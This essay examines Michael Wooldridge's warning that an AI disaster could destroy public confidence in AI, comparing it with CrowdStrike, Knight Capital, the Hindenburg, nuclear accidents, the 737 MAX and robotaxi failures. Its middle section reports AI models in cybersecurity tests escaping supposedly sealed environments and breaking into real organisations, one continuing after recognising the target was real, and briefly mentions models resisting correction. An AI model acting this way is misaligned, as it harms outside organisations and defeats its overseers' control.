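It matters who is talking about extinction. In October 2026, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, wrote in *Expert Comment* about AI companies that warn of existential risks from their own technology. They argued that the public, which "funds and fuels" this technology, should demand more than promises of economic growth.

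Their demand makes sense whether or not the companies are sincere. If a company believes its warning, it is asking the public to accept a risk of death in return for growth that many may never share in. If it doesn't believe the warning, the public has even less reason to trust its promises. Wooldridge's objection is narrower because it depends on the danger being implausible.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, went further and treated the warnings as a tactic. In 1953 American cigarette companies responded to evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the debate with possible future dangers. That could well suit them, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful, and nobody can sue over a disaster that hasn't happened.

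However, a warning that suits the companies can still be true. Russell, a university professor, gives much the same warning, and he wants regulators to stop the companies from releasing systems they can't show to be safe. Whether a company accepts rules that go against its interests is a better test of its sincerity.

### Where the two arguments meet

Russell and Wooldridge both blame competition for pushing companies to release systems before testing them properly. A hurried company is more likely to miss both ordinary bugs and signs that a model is pursuing the wrong aim.

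Russell gave the Lords a good explanation of why a Hindenburg moment could be so large. If seagulls fly into an aircraft engine and cause a crash, he said, nobody expects seagulls everywhere to start doing the same, but that is what happens with software. The same reasoning applies to Wooldridge's example of a lethal update for self-driving cars. Russell wanted regulators to be able to recall an AI system, as they had grounded the Boeing 737 MAX. His proposed ban on impersonating people would also partly meet Wooldridge's call for chatbots that nobody could mistake for a human.

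Wooldridge and Russell differ more over what the rules should cover. In 2017 Wooldridge thought that "knee-jerk legislation" about AI was unlikely to be appropriate, and preferred to look at particular areas such as health, insurance and finance. Rules for health care could apply to a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, but not to a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers, because that isn't a health or financial problem. Russell wanted developers to guarantee that this couldn't happen, though he didn't think they were able to.

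### What would change their minds?

Wooldridge has asked for a plausible scenario and Russell for a guarantee. Neither is likely to get exactly what he asked for, but more modest evidence should still shift their views.

| Question | Evidence that should reassure Russell | Evidence that should worry Wooldridge |
|---|---|---|
| Do models pursue harmful aims? | Unsanctioned actions get rarer as models improve, even when a model can't tell that it is in a test | Models resist correction in ordinary use, with no test instructions to explain it |
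| How quickly are they improving? | Agents go on failing at long tasks in the physical world | AI research speeds up sharply with little human help |
| Why is the risk low? | Reviewers can give the credit to training and safeguards | Reviewers still give the credit to limited capability, while capability keeps rising |

METR's October review already counts against Wooldridge on the third question. The incidents in testing should worry him somewhat on the first, but they happened under unusual conditions, and a clear case from ordinary use would be much stronger evidence.

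The companies hold most of this evidence. A car crash happens in public, but a model that tries to avoid correction may leave no trace outside its developer's records. Outsiders can find out only if the developer lets them investigate and publish their findings.

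## How likely is such a disaster, and would it end interest in AI?

Wooldridge's warning will come true only if an AI system causes a public disaster and people then lose confidence in AI as a whole. For example, if the disaster has a 50% chance of happening, and a 10% chance of causing that loss of confidence if it does, the chance of a Hindenburg moment is 5%.

Recent failures make such a disaster fairly plausible, but it is much more doubtful that one would destroy confidence in AI, partly because the *Hindenburg* fire did less to end airships than Wooldridge suggests.

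### The faulty update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a routine update that crashed their Windows computers. The update was for a program that watches a computer for signs of an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) of its investigation, the program expected 20 items of data and the update supplied 21. The program then tried to read a part of the computer's memory that it shouldn't have, which crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike had tested the feature, and four earlier updates of the same type had worked.

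The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* cites a Microsoft estimate that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But some of them were at airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals interrupted critical care, according to *CrowdStrike Chaos Highlights Key Cyber Vulnerabilities with Software Updates* (2024), a post by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. Delta Air Lines had trouble tracking its crews for nearly a week and cancelled about 30% of its flights. It had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, and the outage cost it $500 million, according to Flying's *IT Outage Cost Delta Air Lines $500 Million*.

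AI didn't cause the CrowdStrike crashes. The company's program uses machine learning to spot threats, but the same mismatch would have crashed a program that didn't. People made an ordinary mistake, and an automatic update copied it to millions of computers within hours. The lethal update for self-driving cars in Wooldridge's example would work the same way.

CrowdStrike now releases this kind of update in stages, which limits the harm a faulty one can do. Suppose a faulty update makes a robotaxi cause a fatal crash once every 1,000 hours of driving, and a company has 4,500 cars that each drive ten hours a day. If every car gets the update at once, the company can expect 45 fatal crashes on the first day. If only 45 cars get it at first, the company can expect the first crash after about two days and can then stop the rollout.

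Releasing an update in stages doesn't help much when the fault has a rare trigger. If the software fails only in heavy snow, those 45 cars may drive for weeks without trouble, and the whole fleet will have the update by the time it snows. The four harmless updates gave CrowdStrike similar false reassurance.

### Self-driving cars on closed roads

The real cases closest to Wooldridge's car example involve Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could not recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways. Cars had driven into closed areas in San Francisco and Phoenix, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

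The problem came back when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Another car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were deliberately slowing the traffic, and a driver's video of it spread widely online. California's Department of Motor Vehicles decided that Waymo's fixes had not worked. From 11 November it banned the company from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every other market. It had already halted freeway rides in California once before in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

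Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars over the closed lanes. It issued a second recall the same day because the cars did not stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand.

AI was the cause here. The cars misread the road, the part of driving that Wooldridge had called hard in 2020, and kept doing so after Waymo tried to fix the problem. But nobody was hurt, and none of the eleven cars hit anything. Every car had the same weakness because they all shared the same software, but that also meant Waymo could keep the entire fleet off freeways, which nobody could do with thousands of bad human drivers.

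Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), in *Fortune*, contrasts a similar claim with California's ban. Both could be justified, because a low average doesn't rule out a day with many deaths. Suppose human drivers making the same journeys would kill ten people a year, in many separate crashes. A fleet that is 95% safer would kill one person every two years. If a bad update also killed 50 people once every 20 years, that would add an average of 2.5 deaths a year, for a total of three. That is still far fewer than ten, but people would remember the day the fleet killed 50. Banning the cars would then make the public less safe.

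### Attacks on other people's computers

Airlines can have this kind of trouble without AI. In September 2025 attackers disabled check-in software that Collins Aerospace supplies to airports, and staff at Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin had to check passengers in by hand. The attackers used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and criminals were using it long before they had AI.

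AI can reduce the human work an attack takes, though. Two months later Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used the company's Claude model against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. Claude also gave the attackers passwords that didn't work, so the unreliability that Wooldridge complains about hindered them.

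The attackers in those cases were people, but the incidents of 2026 are closer to an AI agent causing a break-in by itself. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sealed environment and got into the computers of Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

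Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which its models had broken into real systems, at three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had instructions to break into a fictional target, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests had left their supposedly sealed environment connected to the internet. In the most serious case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

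People left real systems open to the AI models, and the models attacked them, so both were causes. Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That seems fair for its newest model, which stopped once it identified its target as real, but is harder to accept for the oldest of the three, which identified the system as real in all four of its runs and kept attacking it.

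The known harm was small, and the two organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, but this was partly luck. In one test, the made-up target happened to share its name with a real company's web address, and that company could have been an airline instead. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that Kok Tin Gan, who runs a cybersecurity firm, expects more incidents like these.

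### A decision that brings down a company

Wooldridge's third example has a close precedent from 2012, again without any AI. Knight Capital was a large American stockbroker that used an automatic system to send its customers' orders to stock exchanges. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight had left a disused function in the system and had broken that function in 2005 by moving some code. In July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, which reactivated the function.

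The system no longer detected when it had completed an order, so it kept sending more. In the first 45 minutes of trading on 1 August, it sent more than four million orders while trying to complete 212. Knight eventually lost over $460 million. Investors rescued it within days, and a rival took it over within a year.

Before the market opened, another of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. The SEC also criticised Knight for lacking an adequate control at the last step, such as one that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Such a check would have caught the fault almost immediately. A check on an AI system that decides which loans to make or which firms to buy would be much harder to write, because there may be no simple number to compare the decision with.

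Zillow, an American property company, came closer to an AI version of this. It used machine learning to help price houses that it bought and resold. It closed that business in 2021 because prices were much less predictable than it had thought. It wrote off more than $500 million and cut about a quarter of its staff, but it survived. The software was only part of the problem, since managers had decided how much money to risk on its forecasts.

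### How likely is the disaster?

A Hindenburg moment requires an event in which AI causes the harm, the harm is large, and the public sees it happen. Real cases so far have had only some of these features.

| Event | Was AI the cause? | Was the harm large? | Did the public see it happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | No | Yes, but mostly to one company | No |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | No | Yes | Yes |
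| Waymo's closed lanes, 2026 | Yes | No | Partly, through one video |
| Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, 2026 | Yes, along with human mistakes | No | No |

The ordinary software did far more damage than the AI, mainly because of what it had access to. Knight's system could spend the firm's money without anyone's approval, and CrowdStrike's program ran on computers that airlines couldn't work without. Companies are now giving AI agents the same sort of access, and agents fail in ways that are harder to predict than a missing data field. This is the best reason to think Wooldridge is right about the first half of his warning.

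These cases are too few and too different to estimate a probability from. An AI failure that costs hundreds of millions and makes headlines around the world seems more likely than not over the next several years, since failures of ordinary software have already done so at least twice. A fleet of self-driving cars killing dozens of people in one day seems much less likely, because robotaxi companies can release updates in stages and a California regulator has already restricted a fleet before anyone died.

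### What ended the airships?

The airship *Hindenburg* was landing at Lakehurst, New Jersey, on 6 May 1937 when the hydrogen that held it up caught fire. The airship burned in less than a minute. The fire killed 35 of the 97 people on board and a man on the ground. Newsreel crews filmed it, and radio stations broadcast a reporter's anguished description. Investigators never proved what started the fire, though the usual explanation is that a spark of static electricity lit leaking gas.

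Other airship crashes had killed more people than the Hindenburg. The British R101 crashed in France on its way to India in October 1930, killing 48 people. The US Navy's USS *Akron* went down in a storm off New Jersey in April 1933, killing 73. The *Akron* used helium, which doesn't burn, but large airships were fragile in bad weather whatever gas they used.

The crash of the British airship R101 fits Wooldridge's argument better than the *Hindenburg* does. The British air minister, Lord Thomson, wanted to fly to India and back in time for a conference of the Empire's leaders. Engineers had just lengthened the ship, and officials let it leave after one short trial flight that never reached full speed. Thomson died in the crash. Britain then scrapped its other big airship and gave up on the technology, so a disaster after hurried testing ended one country's interest even though the crash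 wasn't filmed.

The American navy lost the *Akron*'s sister ship, the *Macon*, in 1935 and built no more large airships of this type. By 1937 the industry had shrunk to one German company with two passenger ships that crossed oceans. The older one, the *Graf Zeppelin*, was flying home from Brazil when the *Hindenburg* burned, and it never carried paying passengers after that flight. Wooldridge is right in the narrow sense that the fire stopped passenger flights at once.

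After the *Hindenburg* fire, the Zeppelin company still finished a sister ship, which it planned to fill with helium. Almost all the world's helium came from the United States, whose long-standing export restrictions had left German ships dependent on hydrogen. Congress changed the law after the fire so that Germany could buy some. But after Hitler annexed Austria in March 1938, the American interior secretary, Harold Ickes, refused to release the gas because it might have military uses. The new ship flew on hydrogen without paying passengers until 1939, and the German government broke it up for its metal the next year.

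Airships would soon have lost their passengers to aeroplanes anyway. Pan American started carrying passengers across the Pacific in 1936 and across the Atlantic in June 1939, in flying boats that were more than twice as fast as the *Hindenburg*. War broke out that September. If the *Hindenburg* had landed safely, it would probably have flown for about two more years before the war ended its service. By 1945, airliners could cross the ocean in less than a day.

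So the fire brought forward the end of the passenger airship by a few years. The film may have made a revival after the war harder, but it's hard to see who would have paid for one. The US Navy kept using blimps, smaller airships without a rigid frame, until 1962.

### Three technologies that survived

Of the technologies that came after airships, nuclear power best supports Wooldridge's argument. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor's core melted. Nobody died and little radiation escaped, but American power companies ordered no new reactors for decades afterwards.

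But utilities had almost stopped ordering new reactors before the accident, because building costs were soaring and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. They also finished many of the reactors they had already started, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from about 11% at the time of the accident to about 19% in 1990. The accident led to stricter rules, which made new reactors even more expensive, so it probably deepened the existing decline in orders.

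The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 was far worse. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months, and United Nations agencies later estimated that radiation might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people. Italians voted against nuclear power the next year, and Italy closed its last reactors in 1990. France, which had little coal or oil, kept building reactors and eventually got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Chernobyl's surviving reactors were restarted, and the last one ran until 2000.

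Boeing's 737 MAX is closer to the commercial race Wooldridge describes. Boeing was hurrying to match a more efficient Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. It added software that could push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. When that sensor failed, pilots could not overcome the software, and two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the MAX around the world, for 20 months in the United States, and the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Yet airlines carried more passengers in 2019 than in any previous year. People blamed the plane, its maker and the regulator that had approved it, but kept flying on other planes.

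In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding information about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

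Waymo was running similar cars in the same city and kept its permits. In August 2026 it had an accident that began much like Cruise's: a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). The next month was Waymo's busiest ever in California, with 1,528,823 rides, according to state figures reported in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). This shows that Cruise's disgrace did not ruin Waymo, though not how customers reacted to the freeway ban in November.

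### What decides how far the damage spreads?

A disaster's effect on a technology seems to depend most on whether customers have a good alternative, whether a government can stop the technology, and whether people think every version of it has the same flaw.

| Case | Did customers have an alternative? | Could a government stop it? | Did the flaw seem to be shared? | What suffered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
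| *Hindenburg* | Yes, liners and soon aeroplanes | Yes | Yes, all German airships used hydrogen | The technology |
| Nuclear accidents | Yes, coal and gas in most countries | Yes, through licences | Partly | New building in many countries |
| 737 MAX | Yes, other airliners | Yes | Only within that model | One product and its maker |
| Cruise | Yes, Waymo and human drivers | Yes | No | One company |
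| CrowdStrike | Not one they could adopt quickly | Not easily | No | Its customers, for days or weeks |

The outage did CrowdStrike little lasting harm. About a year and a half later, its shares were 55% higher than on the day before the outage, according to CRN's *How CrowdStrike Mastered The Comeback*. In 2026 CrowdStrike reported record first-quarter growth in its subscriptions and said it was keeping its customers. Those customers still needed protection from hackers, and the company had found and fixed the specific mistake that caused the outage.

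Among these cases, whether people believed the flaw was shared best distinguishes the disasters that hurt a whole technology from those that hurt one firm. After Chernobyl, Western engineers could argue that the Soviet reactor, unlike theirs, was unstable at low power and had no strong outer building. This argument worked in France but not in Italy. The Zeppelin company could not make a similar argument until it could get helium.

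A company's honesty about a failure also matters. Regulators punished Cruise partly for what it left out of its account, while CrowdStrike published the cause of its outage within three weeks. A company that hides the details makes it harder for its rivals to show that they are different.

### Would people give up AI?

AI is harder to replace than airships were. A passenger who distrusts robotaxis can easily take an ordinary taxi, but programmers, translators and students who stopped using AI would lose time every day and see competitors carry on with it. Many more people also have experience of AI. The *Hindenburg* carried only about 1,000 passengers across the North Atlantic in 1936, so nearly everyone who saw the film of the disaster had never been on an airship. More than a billion people use AI, and most of them would compare any disaster with their own experience of it.

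Governments could quickly stop some kinds of AI but could do little to stop others. California took Waymo off its freeways with one order, but nobody could withdraw a language model that way once thousands of people had downloaded it to their own computers.

The strongest part of Wooldridge's case is that language models share a flaw. Models from every company can give confident wrong answers, and rival companies' models often share weaknesses, as they did in Google's exam. If an agent built on one of them cut off a city's water, a rival couldn't honestly say that its own model was completely different. The flaw would look more like a problem with the technology itself, as hydrogen was for airships, than like one bad sensor.

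Still, AI systems that steer cars, draft letters and look for tumours in scans do different jobs and fail in different ways, even though they use related methods. Someone who stopped trusting robotaxis after they killed many people would have no obvious reason to stop using a translation app. A disaster could well end one use of AI, or set it back by a decade, if that use has good substitutes and needs a government's permission. Robotaxis meet both conditions, and chatbots that give medical advice might too.

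The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 are a small test of this. News organisations around the world reported that AI models had hacked strangers' computers. Both companies kept their customers, and by November investors were bidding up Anthropic's shares. But nobody had died and there was nothing to film, so the public's calm in July is weak evidence about how it would react to a plane crash.

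Investors could lose confidence before users do. British airships ended because the government that funded them gave up on them, and hardly any members of the public had ever been able to fly in one. AI companies need huge sums to train each new generation of models. A disaster that frightened investors could slow the technology down a great deal, even if the public kept using existing models.

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Use of AI grew greatly over the same years, so people can evidently worry about a technology and still rely on it. That makes a sudden mass abandonment of AI less likely, though with concern this common, many people would be ready to believe the worst after an accident.

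In November 2026, American voters sided against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures counted by CNBC. The news site Capital B reported that opponents objected to electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These complaints are about living near data centres or paying for their power, and someone could vote this way and still use a chatbot. The votes look like the trouble nuclear power was in before Three Mile Island, when costs were already holding it back. A disaster would give the same voters another reason to oppose data centres, and companies could then struggle to build them even if hardly anyone stopped using AI.

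## How did commentators receive the warning?

Journalists and bloggers mostly repeated Wooldridge's warning without testing it. A computer security blog made the one substantial criticism, arguing that AI already does serious harm every day, in separate cases that nobody films.

No named AI researcher, safety organisation, AI company or politician appears to have responded publicly to the warning, but that doesn't mean they rejected it. Wooldridge made it in a newspaper interview, without a forecast that researchers could check or a proposal that politicians could support or oppose. Much of the remaining online reaction consisted of reposts and anonymous comments, which show that the story spread but not that anyone with relevant knowledge agreed with it.

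### How the warning changed as it spread

Some commentators who repeated the warning made the disaster sound more likely than Wooldridge had, but *AI and the Hindenburg Warning*, a short unsigned blog post, stayed fairly close to what he said.

| Source | How likely is the disaster? |
|---|---|
| Wooldridge, quoted by Landymore | "a real risk" |
| *AI and the Hindenburg Warning* | "very plausible" |
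| The headline on Landymore's article | AI "is heading for" it |
| RNZ | "going to happen" |

Landymore's article was more cautious than its headline. He wrote that the industry "may be heading" for such a disaster and that the idea was "not unthinkable".

RNZ wrote that Wooldridge had predicted "one of these", meaning a high-stakes failure such as a lethal update for self-driving cars. He could consistently believe this and still call each failure merely plausible. For example, if three independent kinds of disaster each had a 30% chance of happening in the next ten years, the chance of at least one would be about 66%. The prediction covers the accident but not the loss of public trust, which RNZ said only "could" follow.

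The unsigned blog post compared the possible collapse of a company to that of Barings, a British bank that one trader ruined in 1995 by hiding his losses. Barings shows that a single bad decision-maker can destroy an old and respected firm, but it is a poor precedent for a Hindenburg moment because people went on trusting other banks after a Dutch bank bought Barings for a pound.

Landymore, writing for Futurism, changed the subject of the warning more than its strength. He opened by asking whether the AI bubble would burst and bring down the economy, although none of the Wooldridge remarks he quoted is about share prices. He then wrote that Wooldridge's "main concern" was the safety flaws in chatbots. Wooldridge did call human-like chatbots dangerous, but he didn't rank that danger above the others in any of the quotations.

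Landymore added a passage on users' delusions, concluding that AI's "ticking time bomb", its equivalent of the airship's hydrogen, is the millions of conversations that might induce psychosis. This changes the warning from a single public disaster to many that almost nobody sees. His article is therefore a good source for what Wooldridge said, but a poor guide to what worries Wooldridge most.

### The criticism from flyingpenguin

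*The Hindenburg of AI Crashes Every Day, and Nobody Cares*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, is about harms that nobody sees. The post is unsigned, but the blog belongs to a security consultancy. Its president, Davi Ottenheimer, has worked in security for more than 30 years and used to run security at the database company MongoDB, according to flyingpenguin.

In flyingpenguin's view, the *Hindenburg* fire turned people against airships because 36 people died in front of reporters and cameras, so nobody could deny or ignore it. The number of deaths wasn't what set it apart from other airship disasters.

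AI failures usually happen out of sight. The post lists a health insurer's algorithm that denies claims while patients die at home, Tesla software that kills drivers and pedestrians, AI-written police reports with invented evidence, and chatbots that push people towards suicide. Each case has its own victim and lawyers, and the company settles it quietly. The result is "thousands of distributed catastrophes that never coalesce into a single spectacular image", and the post claims that powerful institutions work to keep it that way.

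flyingpenguin concludes that anyone who waits for one great disaster before acting will wait forever, as people have with social media and surveillance. The post compares this to climate change denial and to telling sinners that they can repent later. It also argues that the real failure at Pearl Harbor was ignoring years of warnings before the attack. It calls Wooldridge's approach a "celebrity-only model of societal risk", because the elite notice a harm only when it is dramatic enough.

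The post also says that Wooldridge understands the technology but that his position obliges him to talk about a future risk, because the Royal Society wouldn't reward him for telling his audience that they had enabled disasters already under way.

The accusation about motive is the weakest part of the post. It is made without evidence, and Wooldridge had said publicly in 2023, before he won the prize, that people would die because companies were releasing AI products without proper safeguards.

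The examples also need care, because the post cites almost no sources and states disputed claims as facts. Families of patients sued UnitedHealth, the insurer in the post, in 2023, alleging that it used an algorithm to cut off care. The company replied that the tool does not make coverage decisions. Not every case ends quietly. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla partly to blame for a crash in which a car using Autopilot killed a young woman, and awarded about $243 million.

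The public can also come to connect separate harms without any single disaster. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, after a faulty accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. The case fits the pattern flyingpenguin describes, though Horizon wasn't AI. Each defendant faced the charge alone, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having trouble. Journalists and campaigners worked on the story for years before a television drama made it a national scandal in January 2024. Within five months, Parliament had passed a law quashing hundreds of convictions.

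The Horizon scandal supports flyingpenguin's point about how long such harm can stay hidden, but it shows that "never" is too strong. It is also some evidence against Wooldridge's prediction about public confidence, since it disgraced the Post Office and Fujitsu, which made the system, without turning the British public against computers.

### What Wooldridge could say in reply

Wooldridge does not appear to have answered the post, but his earlier remarks answer part of it. In 2023 he gave the example of a teenager who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot, which is the kind of private harm that flyingpenguin accuses him of ignoring. He has also complained for years, including to Johnathan Bi, that talk of a distant catastrophe distracts from present problems.

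Wooldridge said that companies were selling products without enough testing. He did not tell anyone to wait, and the obvious remedy is to test the products more now. Better testing could prevent some of the private harms as well as the public disaster he warned about.

Wooldridge could add that flyingpenguin has answered a different question. His warning was about what could destroy confidence in AI, and flyingpenguin largely agrees with him on that. Someone can think that only a filmed disaster would turn the public against AI and still think the unfilmed deaths matter just as much.

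But this reply doesn't address what companies would do if they acted on the warning. Suppose a company can fund only one of two safety projects this year. The first removes a 1% chance of a filmed crash that would kill 100 people, so it saves one life on average. The second prevents 20 deaths that would otherwise happen separately, in people's homes. A company that mainly fears losing the public's confidence will choose the first, even though the second saves far more lives. Wooldridge's appeal to the industry's interest in its own survival gives companies a reason to prevent the harms that people will see. He needs a different argument for preventing less visible harms, such as that companies shouldn't sell products that hurt people.

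### Readers who went further than the lecture

Flyingpenguin thought Wooldridge was too soft on AI, while Mustoe used the Faraday lecture to dismiss language models altogether. He wrote that they cannot pass any test for intelligence and never will, that they only produce the most likely next word, and that the public is "being sold a pack of lies".

Wooldridge described the models much more warmly than Mustoe did. In its summary of the lecture, the Royal Society said that the systems "truly are remarkable" before listing their faults, and that researchers were inventing a new field of experimental AI to understand them. Hertford College reported that he credited them with achievements beyond most humans. These statements are compatible with his criticisms, but not with Mustoe's conclusion that the models are worthless.

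Mustoe also attributes to Wooldridge the view that language models have brought "no net increase in benefit for humanity". Even if Wooldridge used those words, they don't rule out great benefits offset by equal harm. Mustoe quotes a longer passage in which Wooldridge says that language models have shown human intelligence to be more complex and nuanced than people had thought. Mustoe takes this as a lesson about the importance of nature, which is also the subject of the book he recommends in the same post. He also complains that Google's AI summaries have stopped people from finding his blog.

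His most serious mistake is his claim that chatbots are "already causing AI psychosis in at least half a million people". The figure, like Landymore's, appears to come from an October 2025 OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of its roughly 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so 800 million people would normally include more than two million with that illness alone.

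Wooldridge made this sort of reading easier by calling chatbots "glorified spreadsheets" in the week of his lecture "This is not the AI we were promised". Listeners could reasonably assume that he thought little of chatbots.

Other listeners found the talk more balanced. Kin, in *Michael Faraday Prize lecture on contemporary AI systems*, recommended it to fellow learners on the forum of DeepLearning.AI, which teaches AI courses, and praised its humour and sincerity. Another member, who has an AI agent called Cordelia, agreed that AI systems are not rational minds but thought people could still have a relationship with one, as children do with toys, if they understood what it was. That member feared the effect on society if people used AI widely without this understanding. These are ordinary users' opinions, so they are weak evidence about AI. But the second member's view is a fair challenge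 to Wooldridge's advice that chatbots should sound like machines, because it suggests that a friendly voice may be harmless to someone who isn't fooled by it.

### A robotics newsletter on the race

Robots and Startups, a newsletter for people who build and fund robots, discussed Wooldridge's account of competition, drawing on his book and a May 2026 newspaper interview. It mentioned the February lecture but not the Hindenburg warning. It quoted him on why wealthy companies pursue a technology they say frightens them: they think that "if we back down and we don't pursue it, somebody else will".

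According to the newsletter, he now thinks that people who worry about job losses are also worrying about the wrong thing. If that summary is accurate, he has changed his mind since 2015, when unemployment was his chief concern. The newsletter says he lies awake worrying that a few powerful companies are wasting data, money and energy on a race that may benefit nobody. This waste is constant, with no single dramatic moment, so by May he was describing at least one danger in the way flyingpenguin had wanted, though he was talking about wasted resources, not people AI had injured.

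The newsletter's author thought mechanism design could supply rules for what robots do when they meet. Suppose two delivery robots from different makers meet in a hospital corridor with room for only one. Waiting would cost the first robot's owner 5 and the second's owner 2, so the first should go ahead. If the hospital simply asks which delivery is more urgent, both makers will program their robots to exaggerate.

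Under a better rule, the robot reporting the higher cost goes first, and its owner pays the hospital the cost that the other robot reported. If both are honest, the first robot goes ahead and its owner pays 2 to avoid a cost of 5. The second robot could get ahead by claiming a cost of 6, but its owner would then pay 5 to avoid a cost of only 2. So neither gains by lying. The rule works because the hospital can impose it on every robot in the building, but nobody yet has that sort of authority over all the companies in the AI race.

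The same issue included advice for robotics founders from Sebastian Thrun, who started Google's self-driving car project. He told them to keep moving forward through their mistakes, since that is the only way to gain hindsight, and to make friends with regulators early. The first suggestion is sensible in a laboratory, where a mistake breaks a robot, but on a public road it is close to what Wooldridge fears.
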